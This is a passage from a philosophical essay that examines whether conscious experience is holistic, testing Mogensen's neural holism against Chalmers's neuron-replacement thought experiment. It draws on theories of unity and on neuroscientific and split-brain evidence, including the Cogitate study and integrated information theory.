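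Mogensen says that a part of a total state is *conscious* only because of the whole, whereas the view Lee describes says that the part *exists* because of the whole. A contract illustrates the difference. It consists of its clauses, and the words of any clause could exist on a loose sheet of paper, but the clause is legally binding only because it belongs to a valid contract. In the same way, the neural activity that encodes the pain could exist without the rest of the pattern but be conscious only when it belongs to the pattern. It is therefore not circular to say that the whole depends on its parts for its existence and that the parts depend on the whole for being conscious.

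This reply works only if the state that is in fact an experience could have existed without being conscious. An identity theorist can say that it could have, just as someone who is now a president could have existed without being one. Anyone who thinks that a pain is conscious by nature will say that whatever makes it conscious also makes it exist. Mogensen's comparison with sound waves doesn't help him, because a sound wave can't exist without a medium to travel through. The comparison fits the field view Lee describes better than it fits Mogensen's own definition.

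Mogensen's claim therefore avoids an objection to the idea that parts owe their *existence* to the whole, provided that he gives up the picture of experiences as mere disturbances in a field. Other arguments in Lee's paper may still apply. An argument that experiences can be *conscious* independently would contradict Mogensen's claim too, however weak that claim is in other respects.

Philippe Chuard makes a related point about experiences that last for some time, such as hearing a song. Atomism, in his sense, is the view that such an experience is just a succession of its parts. He argues that some forms of holism, and the main reasons for holism, are compatible with this view. A whole can determine something about its parts even if it consists only of those parts. Mogensen's claim is incompatible with atomism in the sense at issue here, which says that the parts are conscious independently,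 but it is compatible with what Chuard's atomists say the whole is made of.

### Connections instead of a prior whole

Wiese objects that positing a single global state doesn't solve the problem of unity. Suppose someone asks why the woman hears the birds and feels the pain in one experience rather than two. If a holist answers that both belong to one total state, we can still ask what makes it one state. Saying that its parts occur together would only restate what we wanted to explain. In chapter 4 of *Experienced Wholeness*, Wiese goes through several other accounts of unity and combines them in what he calls the Mélange Model.

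A holist can say that explanation has to stop somewhere. According to Chalmers, Lee raised worries about treating a complex state as basic and answered them by comparing it to the wave function in quantum mechanics, which some take to be a single basic state despite its complexity. A holist who takes the total state to be basic could accept this answer. Mogensen can't, because he identifies the total state with brain activity, and scientists can ask what holds that activity together. He would answer that groups of neurons exchange information and jointly encode one scene. This is more informative than saying that there is a total state, but it explains unity by integration, which atomists can also appeal to. The objection therefore weakens the argument from unity more than it weakens holism itself.

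Farid Masrour proposes that unity comes from connections among experiences. Cheng reports that Masrour contrasts the view that some form of oneness is the most fundamental fact behind unity with the view that it isn't, and prefers the latter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness*, Masrour calls the first view "Newtonian" and the second "Leibnizian". Newton thought that space exists whether or not it contains any objects, while Leibniz thought that space is a system of relations among objects. Likewise, a Leibnizian about consciousness can say that an overall experience exists because particular experiences are suitably related.

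The difficulty is to find a relation that connects everything in an experience. Spatial relations may connect the birdsong to the tree but not to a mood of melancholy. Sebastian Watzl considers whether the organisation of experience around a centre of attention could explain its unity. This organisation covers more than spatial relations do, since even a mood can be in the background while someone reads. But he also considers whether it shows that individual experiences depend on the whole, so an appeal to attention doesn't automatically favour the Leibnizian.

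A Leibnizian could allow indirect connections instead. The pain might be connected to the woman's thought about it, the thought to her melancholy, and so on. But some philosophers who study patients with divided brains deny that experiencing the pain together with the thought, and the thought together with the melancholy, always means experiencing the pain together with the melancholy, though this may seem obvious. If the inference can fail, unity might be partial, and a chain of connections wouldn't guarantee one overall experience.

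Masrour's proposal contradicts any holism that treats the unity of the total state as the basic fact. It still allows experiences to depend on one another, since someone could hold that an experience is conscious only when it is suitably connected to others. But that wouldn't give Mogensen the result he wants. After the surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons, the activity encoding the crowd's roar is still connected to the activity encoding his headache. If connections among biological states were enough for consciousness, Joe would hear the roar and feel the headache without seeing.

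### Experiences that belong to smaller subjects

Luke Roelofs defends the possibility that experiences belonging to different subjects could be unified with each other. He considers three objections, based on subsumption, on the way unified experiences depend on each other, and on our inability to imagine such a case. He concludes that suitably related subjects could make up a single overarching consciousness without ceasing to be subjects themselves. He thinks this is probably possible only if the subjects overlap, either because they share parts or because one is part of another.

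*Combining Minds*, Roelofs's longer work on the topic, suggests how experiences could be unified in such a case. When you see the front of a tomato, you normally have some sense that it has a back, although you can't see it. Philosophers call this amodal perception. Roelofs thinks each experience in a unified field similarly indicates the other experiences it is unified with. The woman's pain would in some way point to her experience of the birdsong, even if the pain also belonged to a smaller subject within her that didn't hear the birds.

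If this is coherent, unity doesn't show that the parts of an experience couldn't be conscious separately. That challenges every version of holism that relies on the argument from unity, including Mogensen's. It also directly challenges the rule he seems to need for Joe, that an integrated pattern can't be an experience of its own if it belongs to a larger one, because a smaller subject could have experiences while belonging to a larger system.

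Still, Roelofs defends only a possibility, and a biological theorist can grant that the concept of a subject allows for smaller subjects within Dave while thinking that his brain doesn't contain any. Another problem is that the comparison with amodal perception seems to fit Sprigge's holism better than Dainton's description of ordinary experience. If the pain indicates the birdsong, its character should change when the birds stop singing. The change may be too slight to notice, but then introspection would give the comparison little support, and its appeal would depend on how well it explains unity.

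### One experience without parts

Michael Tye avoids the question of whether the whole experience is prior to its parts by denying that experiences have other experiences as parts. Raymont (2005), in *Conscious Unity*, calls the view Tye rejects the "Experiential Parts View". For Tye, unity concerns what a person's single experience represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, his proposal doesn't analyse a relation between experiences, because he thinks a person has only one.

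Bayne's holism requires experiences to have experiential parts, which Tye's view denies. Sprigge's and Mogensen's versions say that all the experiential parts of a total state are conscious because of the whole. If a total state has no such parts, this claim is only trivially true, because there is nothing for it to apply to. Mogensen's derivation of neural holism would then fail too, because it identifies the parts of an experience with parts of a pattern of brain activity.

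This needn't trouble Mogensen much. He could drop that identity and say that only the overall pattern is an experience, and that its parts just help determine what it represents. The activity encoding Dave's headache would then never have been an experience, so nobody would expect it to survive as one when surgeons remove the rest. But Tye's view leaves open whether Joe's remaining neurons have become a new overall pattern with a single experience of sound and pain. Blind people, after all, presumably have single experiences that represent no colours.

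Tye must also explain what stays the same when the birds stop and the pain continues. He can say that one experience continues to represent the pain after it stops representing birdsong. This seems adequate, though someone who thinks that the character of an experience goes beyond what it represents will want a fuller explanation. According to the abstract of the talk *Perceptual Experiences and their Parts*, the part-whole view survives the usual objections from James, Searle and Tye, and the unified-field view has important difficulties of its own. The abstract doesn't claim to offer a decisive argument, and one may be hard to find, since ordinary talk of "the pain" and "the sound" is compatible with both views.

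### Explaining unity by causal integration

A simpler proposal is that experiences are unified when the brain integrates them causally. The woman's pain affects how well she listens to the birds, she can report both at once, and both can influence her decision to go indoors. An atomist can say that each experience is conscious in its own right, and that their interaction produces an experience of the two together.

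Holger Thiel discusses a view with this structure, which he calls phenomenal moderatism. It says that single phenomenal states make up a total phenomenal state if they are integrated, which gives the atomist the missing account of what binds them together. The question it answers is modelled on an older one about when several objects make up a further object. Planks in a timber yard don't make up a ship, but they might once a shipwright has joined them.

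Bayne and Chalmers distinguish two kinds of unity. Two conscious states have access unity when the subject can use both contents together in reporting, reasoning or acting. They have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have them together. The atomist's appeal to causal integration explains access unity fairly directly, but it is less clear why integration should produce phenomenal unity. Two people on the telephone constantly affect each other's experiences, yet nobody thinks this creates an experience that includes both of theirs. The atomist has to say that the integration within one brain is of a different kind, or much tighter, and that this difference matters for phenomenal unity.

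However, a biological holist like Mogensen, who identifies a total state with activity that binds different groups of neurons together, also needs to explain why that kind of binding goes with one overall experience. Calling the relation an identity may make further explanation unnecessary, but an atomist can also identify joint experiences with integrated activity, while adding that smaller portions of the activity are conscious independently.

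Causal integration can also fail, so it can't guarantee the *necessary* unity that Bayne and Chalmers's thesis requires. This objection is serious only for someone who is sure that unity is necessary. Bayne and Chalmers are not certain that their thesis is true, and people's judgements about their own experience support at most the claim that it is normally unified. If unity is only a normal feature of working brains, a mechanism that normally works is the right kind of explanation for it, and the argument from unity gives holism little advantage.

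The choice between these explanations matters a great deal in Joe's case. The replacements preserve every causal connection, so the activity in his remaining neurons is as well integrated as before. An atomist who holds a biological theory should say that this activity is still conscious, that its parts still make up one overall experience, and that the silicon contributes information but no visual experience. Joe would then be wrong about whether he sees the uniforms, as Chalmers's argument requires. A biological holist can resist this conclusion only by holding that brain activity produces no experience of its own when the larger pattern it belongs to isn't biological. The argument from unity doesn't support that claim. The best support for it would be evidence that activity in part of a brain, however strong, is never enough for experience.

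## Laboratory evidence: local and global brain activity

According to neural holism, the activity encoding the roar of the crowd produces an experience only as part of a larger pattern that integrates information from many groups of neurons. This is a claim about the brain, so experiments could show that it is false. If activity in one small region of cortex were enough for an experience, Mogensen would have no good reason to deny that Joe still hears the crowd after chips have replaced his visual neurons.

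Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain an experience requires. On localist theories, activity within the visual cortex can be enough for seeing something, while on global theories, experience requires activity that links widely separated regions. Most of the relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions, such as whether the front of the brain contributes to experience at all, so working out what they imply for holism takes some care.

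### Seeing colour before motion

Different areas of the visual cortex specialise in different features. Cells in V4 respond strongly to colour, and cells in V5, also known as MT, respond to motion. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels argued in the late 1990s that activity in each of these areas produces its own "micro-consciousness", such as an experience of a colour or of a movement, and that the brain then joins these experiences. Bayne, in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, classes this as a radical form of atomism.

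The best-known evidence for the view is a time lag. In 1997, Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki showed people squares that kept switching between red and green and between moving up and moving down. The viewers had to say which colour went with which direction. The two changes seemed simultaneous to them when the direction changed about 70 to 80 milliseconds before the colour. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that people see a change of colour slightly earlier than a simultaneous change of motion. If so, the two experiences start at different times, which suggests that separate processes produce them.

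In 2002, Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston explained the lag differently. They found it when the squares changed rapidly but not when they changed slowly, and people's reaction times didn't show a matching delay for motion. They suggested that viewers of the fast display match up the wrong moments. If so, the lag reflects how people judge timing and may tell us little about when each experience begins.

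Even if people do see colour first, it doesn't follow that either experience is independent of a larger whole. The viewers were awake and having other experiences before the square changed. The lag would show that two additions to an ongoing experience arrived at slightly different times, and a holist can accept that.

### Whether features are ever conscious unbound

Bayne objects that people don't experience colours and shapes in the loose form that Zeki and Bartels describe. When the woman in the garden looks at her book, her visual system has to join the red to the rectangular shape and the green to the tree, and keep each set of features together so that the rest of her mind can treat it as a unit. Psychologists call this feature binding. If features were conscious before binding, she should be able to experience a red that wasn't the colour of anything, or a shape with no colour or location.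 The psychologist Anne Treisman wrote that it seems "impossible to even imagine free-floating shapes, colours, or sizes".

Bayne claims that most kinds of perceptual feature are conscious only as parts of bound percepts. He doesn't think that everything in experience is bound to an object. Someone can feel anxious without being anxious about anything, and it is unclear what binding would mean for smells. He also denies that binding makes a percept conscious, because binding happens unconsciously too. For example, a word that someone doesn't consciously see can speed up her response to a related word, so her brain must have put the parts of the unseen word together.

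Zeki and Bartels could reply that unbound experiences occur but last less than a tenth of a second, too short for anyone to notice. This would protect the theory, but then nobody could confirm it by asking people what they see. Without independent evidence for these brief experiences, Bayne's description is more believable.

He uses a similar argument against Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie, who think that each sense produces its own stream of experience. A sound that follows a flash can change when the flash seems to happen, and a touch at a particular location can help people tell colours apart there. He argues that the senses therefore influence each other too much to produce separate streams. But like the McGurk effect, these findings concern only what causes an experience, not whether it is conscious independently.

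The objection about binding also applies only to the kind of atomism on which the basic experiences are of single features, such as color. An atomist could instead hold that activity in the visual cortex produces an experience of the whole red book, with its features already bound, and that this experience would be conscious whether or not the woman heard any birds.

### Feedback within the visual cortex

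Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory fits this description. Signals from the eyes travel forward through a series of visual areas, and later areas then send feedback to earlier ones. According to the theory, the initial forward sweep is unconscious and visual experience begins with the feedback. The summary in *Conscious birds* distinguishes "seeing", which requires feedback only within sensory areas, from "knowing", which requires it to extend to prefrontal areas and makes the experience available for report and working memory. Bayne reads the theory as atomist because it does not require the feedback loops of different senses to connect.

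Lamme and his colleagues recorded from cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, while monkeys looked at a screen covered in short lines. The lines in one patch had a different slant, which made the patch stand out as a figure. At first the cells responded equally to lines inside and outside the patch, but roughly a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, the response to lines inside it became stronger. Each V1 cell receives input from only a tiny part of the scene, so the extra response probably depended on feedback from brain areas that cover more of it. When the experimenters masked the figure by quickly replacing it with another picture, the early response remained but the extra response disappeared. In trials without a mask, the extra response was largely missing when a monkey failed to detect the figure.

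In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested whether feedback matters in people. A magnetic pulse over V5 can make someone see a moving flash of light that isn't there. When the experimenters applied a second pulse over V1 a few hundredths of a second later, people often saw a flash that didn't move, or no flash at all. The most natural explanation is that V5 has to send signals back to V1 before anyone experiences the motion. This supports Lamme and creates a problem for Zeki and Bartels, whose view implies that activity in V5 should be enough to experience motion.

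The masking experiments are harder to interpret. A mask is useful as evidence for Lamme only if it disrupts feedback while leaving the forward sweep largely intact. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a 2025 vision study, acknowledges that this assumption is disputed, because early masks might just make the signal noisier. But it reports that a decoder trained and tested on early-mask trials still worked well, and that performance dropped when the decoder was trained with one kind of mask and tested with the other. This suggests that the early mask changed how the brain represented the images and didn't only weaken the signal.

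But a mask that disrupts feedback in the visual cortex can also stop information from reaching the rest of the brain. Supporters of global theories also use masking experiments and expect the same loss of experience. To tell the theories apart, researchers need a case in which local feedback continues but information does not reach the rest of the brain.

The attentional blink may provide one. People who have just spotted a target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that follows a fraction of a second later. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* compares the blink with masking under conditions where people do equally badly at the task. In scalp recordings of electrical activity, the forward sweep was similar in both conditions. But between 140 and 250 milliseconds after an image appeared, the recordings made during the blink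 contained more information about lined-up edges and an illusion in the images than those made under masking. The researchers conclude that the blink spares local feedback.

Lamme can say that people briefly see the target during the blink but can't report it, whereas a global theorist will say that they process it without experiencing it. Both accounts predict the same failure to report, so the experiment can't be used to tell which is right. It does show that local feedback can occur without successful report in healthy people.

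Ned Block accepts an account much like Lamme's and combines it with a biological theory of consciousness. The two are separable, since feedback is a pattern of connections that a silicon system could also have. Anyone who thinks the loops must consist of neurons should expect Joe's auditory loops to keep producing experience after his visual loops have been replaced with silicon. Block's views together therefore lead to the description of Joe that Mogensen wants to avoid.

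### Broadcasting to the rest of the brain

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version based on networks of neurons. On this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, competing for access to a system that can send information throughout the brain. When one gains access, activity spreads rapidly and sustains itself, which Dehaene calls "ignition". The information then becomes available for speech, memory and planning, and the theory identifies this availability with consciousness. In Dehaene's experiments, words that a mask kept people from seeing produced activity mainly in visual areas. Words that people saw also produced strong activity in the parietal and frontal lobes.

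Bayne thinks the theory suggests holism, because its supporters typically say that the winner takes all and that the workspace admits only one representational state at a time. If the woman experiences her pain and the birdsong together, both must belong to the single state that won. Lee considers the theory compatible with atomism.

Lee's conclusion is easier to understand if we separate how far information travels from how much information travels together. A weather forecast can reach a whole country whether or not the station also broadcasts the news. Similarly, information about the pain might become conscious because it reaches the whole brain, regardless of what else does. The theory would then be global, since local activity would never be enough for experience, but the pain wouldn't depend on being part of a larger experience. The rule that only one state can enter the workspace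 is compatible with this, because that state might sometimes contain only a pain.

This disagreement affects whether Joe can keep hearing the crowd's roar after his visual neurons are gone. He can if information about the roar is conscious simply because neurons broadcast it. Mogensen's argument requires the holist reading, on which the roar is conscious only as part of everything in the workspace.

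Bayne has two further reasons for favouring a global picture. First, things compete to enter consciousness. Whether a sound gets in depends on how strong its competitors are, which would be strange if each sense produced experience by an independent mechanism. Second, states such as being awake, dreaming or delirious affect all of a person's experience at once, and people usually lose or regain consciousness as a whole rather than one sense at a time. But an atomist theory could also explain this second pattern if experiences in different parts of the brain all depend on a shared system, such as the brainstem systems that keep a person awake. In the same way, each bulb in a house produces its own light, but they all go out in a power cut. The competition is somewhat better evidence for Bayne, but it might only show that experiences produced separately can suppress one another.

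### The Cogitate Consortium's test

The Cogitate Consortium tested workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal unity in a physical system. Before seeing the results, supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

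The study had 256 participants. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. The participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced forward, left or right and lasted half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular targets. When the targets were a certain face and a certain object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task. This helped the researchers separate the activity involved in seeing an image from the activity involved in doing something with it.

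The theories disagreed about where the brain would carry information about what people saw. Workspace theory requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to carry it. On integrated information theory, the important region is a "hot zone" towards the back that covers parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. Using electrodes at the back, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. With prefrontal electrodes, accuracy was about 70 per cent, and only briefly. The computer could also tell which way a face was pointing from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones. In magnetic recordings, prefrontal activity gave 35 per cent accuracy for face direction, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and even this may have come from signals leaking from further back. Adding prefrontal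 activity to posterior activity never improved accuracy in either kind of recording.

The theories also made different predictions about timing. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared and another after it disappeared, since both events change what a person is experiencing. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, because it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image stayed visible, and 25 of the 657 posterior electrodes recorded this. The theory passed the agreed test, though information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while people could presumably still see the direction.

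Finally, integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, and workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between those areas and the prefrontal cortex. The measure both sides had agreed on supported neither prediction. Using another measure, which they hadn't chosen in advance for this test, the researchers did find brief connections with the prefrontal cortex. They found no lasting connections at the back of the brain, but only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This result is therefore less conclusive than the missing bursts.

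*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later critique, concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported their claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for tests in monkeys and mice.

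The main problem for Mogensen is that he cites workspace theory in support of holism, and these results count against some of that theory's predictions. But holism doesn't require the prefrontal cortex. The hot zone at the back of the brain is large and contains areas for several senses, so activity across it could form the kind of integrated whole that Mogensen describes. A theory can be local in the sense that it leaves out the frontal lobes and still deny that any small part of the remaining network is conscious on its own.

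The study didn't directly test recurrent processing theory. Ferrante and colleagues say that this theory also predicts that the back of the brain holds information about an experience, and that local theories of feedback may also predict that activity there lasts as long as the image. Both results fit Lamme's account as well as others. None of the three tests checked whether a loop in the visual cortex could produce an experience without the rest of the brain.

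### From a local correlate to local sufficiency

Researchers call brain activity that reliably accompanies an experience its neural correlate. Nancy Kanwisher proposed that the correlate of seeing a particular feature lies in the same structure that analyses the feature. Activity in MT does track the experience of motion closely, and someone who wants to change only how motion looks should intervene there. Localists take this as evidence that the activity in MT produces the experience.

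Bayne argues that this is a mistake, because the experiments compare people who are conscious throughout. Such comparisons can show which activity makes the difference between seeing motion and seeing something else, which he calls the "differentiating" correlate, but not the "total" correlate, the smallest amount of activity that would be enough for the experience to occur. He says nobody would expect a slice of MT in a bottle to experience motion, however much current a scientist ran through it.

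The bottle case shows that MT can't produce an experience on its own, but localists already accept that. Bayne notes that Block, Chalmers and Christof Koch distinguish an experience's "core" correlate from the background conditions that enable it. The dispute is over what that background must include. If MT needs only oxygen and the brainstem activity that keeps a person awake, the activity in MT could still be an independent experience. If it needs to be part of a pattern that combines information from many parts of the cortex, neural holism is true. An awake person with an intact brain has both kinds of background, so finding a correlate in MT doesn't show which kind is required.

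Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment has the same limitation. It shows that an area can be necessary for seeing motion, and it supports the claim that feedback between V5 and V1 matters. But the people who saw the moving flashes could also hear the equipment and feel the chair, so nobody in the experiment had feedback in the visual cortex without other conscious activity. The same is true of the Cogitate study, whose participants were awake and could see every image.

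Bayne points out that scientists usually vary what a person is conscious of or whether the person is conscious, but seldom both. Studies of binocular rivalry vary what a person is conscious of by showing a different image to each eye, so that what the person sees switches back and forth while the images stay the same. Studies of anaesthesia compare brain activity before and after people lose consciousness. Bayne suspects that researchers will have to vary both together. The most informative test of neural holism would be a case in which a single region is active and the person is awake, in the sense of having working arousal systems, but there is no wider integrated activity. Researchers would also need a way to tell whether that region produced an experience, since the person could not report it.

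If researchers somehow found that the isolated region did produce a small experience, this would refute neural holism, but it might not refute phenomenal holism, since the experience could be a total phenomenal state in its own right. Nor would it show what the region does in a normal brain. Bayne compares experience to a football match with five minutes of stoppage time. If the referee had blown the final whistle after four of them, the play up to that point would have been a complete match, but it doesn't follow that the longer match contains a shorter one. Likewise, a region that could produce an experience in isolation might not produce a separate one when it is part of a larger system.

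### A whole that can shrink

Integrated information theory gives an explicit condition under which a part of a system stops having an experience of its own. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, starts from the idea that every experience is an integrated whole and asks what a physical system must be like to have one. His answer involves a quantity called Φ (phi). Cutting the connections between a system's parts makes its present state carry less information about its own possible past and future states. Φ is roughly the amount of information lost by the least damaging cut. It is zero if signals pass through the system without ever looping back.

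Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain that the current version of the theory includes an "exclusion postulate", which allows only the most integrated of several overlapping systems to be conscious. According to Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, a set of elements is conscious only if no way of dividing it into smaller systems produces one with a higher Φ. Holists need this kind of rule to stop Dave's neurons for everything except smell from counting as an extra subject. The rule works provided that a network including the neurons for smell is more integrated than one without them.

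However, the rule selects the most integrated system, which need not be the largest. Shanahan describes a version of the replacement series in which tiny devices send each replaced neuron's inputs to an outside computer and bring back the outputs. The computer also takes over the connections between replaced neurons. He includes the connections because integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical feedback, and Tononi and Koch think an ordinary digital computer has very little of the relevant kind. As the computer replaces more neurons, Φ gradually falls until it is negligible, though behaviour stays the same. Shanahan concludes that proponents of the theory must accept fading consciousness.

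He doesn't consider replacing the visual neurons first, but the definition he reports has a striking consequence for that case. Suppose that Dave's whole conscious network has a Φ of 100, and that the network without its visual neurons would have a Φ of 70. The smaller network has no experience of its own while the larger one scores higher. As the visual neurons move onto the computer, the larger network's score falls to 90, then 80, then 65. The smaller network still scores 70, because nothing outside a system counts towards its Φ. It is now the more integrated of the two and becomes the conscious whole, so Joe hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing. (The numbers are invented. Moon and Pae explain that nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain, because there are far too many ways to cut it up.)

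So a theory can be fully holist and still lead to Chalmers's Joe, who has no visual experience but praises the colours of the uniforms. Holism protects Mogensen's reply only if the whole can't shrink to just the remaining neurons.

The result depends on what replaces the neurons. Moon and Pae stress that the theory's basic concepts don't rule out silicon. If each chip took the old neuron's place and kept its physical connections, as in Chalmers's version, the larger network might stay as integrated as before, and Joe would then keep all of Dave's experience. Organisational invariance is false on this theory, since two systems can behave in the same way while having different amounts of Φ, but the theory isn't biological in the sense at issue here.

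Moon and Pae also identify a problem for the exclusion postulate. A large part of the brain and a few neurons in V1 might have equal Φ, with no higher value anywhere. The theory offers no principled way to choose between them. A similar tie would occur in Joe's brain when the larger network's score fell to exactly 70.

The last column of the table comparing the theories is based on an assumption most of them don't make, that only neurons can produce the activity a theory requires. Dehaene rejects this assumption, and integrated information theory doesn't include it. Only Block's view already ties experience to biology. The column therefore shows what a biological theorist who adopted each account should say about Joe, and several of the theories' supporters would disagree with those entries.

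| Theory | Can part of a person's experience be conscious independently of the rest? | Vision-first replacement, **assuming that neurons are required** |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-consciousness (Zeki and Bartels) | Yes, even a single colour or movement | Joe hears and feels but does not see |
| Recurrent processing (Lamme) | Yes, given feedback within the relevant sensory areas | Joe hears and feels but does not see |
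| Block's biological view | Yes, given suitable background conditions | Joe hears and feels but does not see |
| Global workspace, on Bayne's reading | No, only as part of the single state in the workspace | Joe has all of Dave's experience or none of it, or it is indeterminate which |
| Global workspace, on Lee's reading | Yes, if the brain broadcasts it | Joe hears and feels but does not see, provided that neurons still broadcast the other information |
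| Integrated information | No, not while it belongs to a more integrated whole | If the chips reduce integration enough, the whole shrinks and Joe hears but does not see; if they preserve it, the result is the same as on Bayne's reading of the workspace |

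## Patient evidence: divided brains, isolated cortex and unnoticed blindness

Experiments on healthy volunteers can't show what one part of the brain would experience by itself, because the rest of the brain is always working too. Some patients come closer to that situation because surgery has cut connections within their brains or a stroke has destroyed one of their senses. Philosophers have used such patients to ask whether a person's experience can divide, whether isolated tissue can be conscious, and whether someone could be blind without noticing. But injury changes how these patients' brains function, whereas replacing Joe's neurons with equivalent chips, by definition, does not change how his functions, so no patient can show what happens to experience when only the material changes.

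### What split-brain surgery divides

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives signals from the right half of the visual field. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives signals from the left half. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested a small group of these patients by showing them objects in only one half of the visual field. When an object appeared on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, but could pick it out with the left hand.

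de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review written jointly by researchers who disagree about these patients, describe some striking examples. One man saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. He could also play a guessing game with himself. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, until his voice reached the right answer. This looks like two people communicating, though the reviewers note that he might have known the digit all along and needed the game to help him say it.

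Other findings suggest that the two sides remain connected in some way. Outside the laboratory, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. They can judge whether two lines, one in each half of the visual field, would meet if extended, and they see motion between a dot on the left and a dot on the right. They can also report where a light appeared anywhere in the visual field, using either hand or speech. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when earlier patients said they saw "nothing", they may have meant they couldn't identify what they saw.

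In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account more directly by testing two patients. The patients' accuracy depended on which side a picture appeared on and whether they had to match or name it, but not on whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. If each hemisphere contained a separate subject who controlled one hand, the choice of hand should have mattered. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness.

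This conclusion depends on how the information reached the hand. Surgeons leave many pathways beneath the cortex intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also learn to exchange cues, for instance when one detects a tiny eye movement that the other caused. Two separate subjects could use such cues to cooperate, so unified behaviour doesn't show that there is only one subject.

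*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a patient known as DDC, found that he was very poor at matching two pictures on opposite sides of his visual field but very confident in his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to be slow and deliberate. His confidence shows that a person can fail to notice a large gap in how their brain combines information. It doesn't show that he was wrong about his experience, since the question was only whether the pictures matched.

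The newest behavioural results favour the classic account. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who had about a centimetre of it left at the back. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, patients looked straight ahead and said how many fingers the experimenter held up to one side. All four had their speech areas in the left hemisphere.

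| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Fingers on the right | Fingers on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

TJ also insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand by pointing with its thumb. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto's team reported, and suggest that cueing may explain the earlier results. All four patients still had their pathways beneath the cortex, yet only BT performed normally, so those pathways don't seem to be enough for normal performance. Tyler Santander and colleagues imaged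 the same patients' brains and found that activity in BT's two hemispheres remained coordinated much as it is in healthy people, which is consistent with this conclusion.

Some of these tests were very short. Someone who could count the fingers half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. TJ's touch results are much stronger evidence, because guessing alone should have given her seven or eight correct answers out of 30. The patients with complete cuts also took the tests within three years of surgery, and people may learn to coordinate their hemispheres over a longer period. The new results show that these patients have the classic disconnection, but not that every split-brain patient has it to the same degree.

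### Two streams, partial unity or one switching stream

Suppose a split-brain patient has a headache while a picture of a key appears on her left and a picture of a ring on her right. Sperry held that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. If so, one stream includes the key and a headache, and the other includes the ring and a second headache just like the first. Holism allows this, since each stream is a complete whole and every experience in it can be conscious because of that whole. A total phenomenal state includes everything its subject is experiencing, so Mogensen would have to count two subjects here or let one subject have two total states.

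If her consciousness is partially unified, she has only one headache. She experiences it together with seeing the key and also together with seeing the ring, but there is nothing it is like for her to see the key and the ring together. Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter have explored views of this kind. An atomist can accommodate this case, because the headache can be conscious by itself and then be joined to each visual experience.

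A holist has more difficulty, because no experience includes all three. By Mogensen's definition, the patient has no total phenomenal state, so his claim implies that none of the three experiences is conscious. He could relax the definition and count the key with the headache as one whole and the headache with the ring as another. The headache would then belong to two wholes at once, and either would be enough to make it conscious. His comparison with a sound wave passing from air into water explains how a pain could move from one whole to another, but not how it could be in both at the same time. The revised view is consistent, but Mogensen would have to give up the idea that each experience depends on the one overall experience a person is having.

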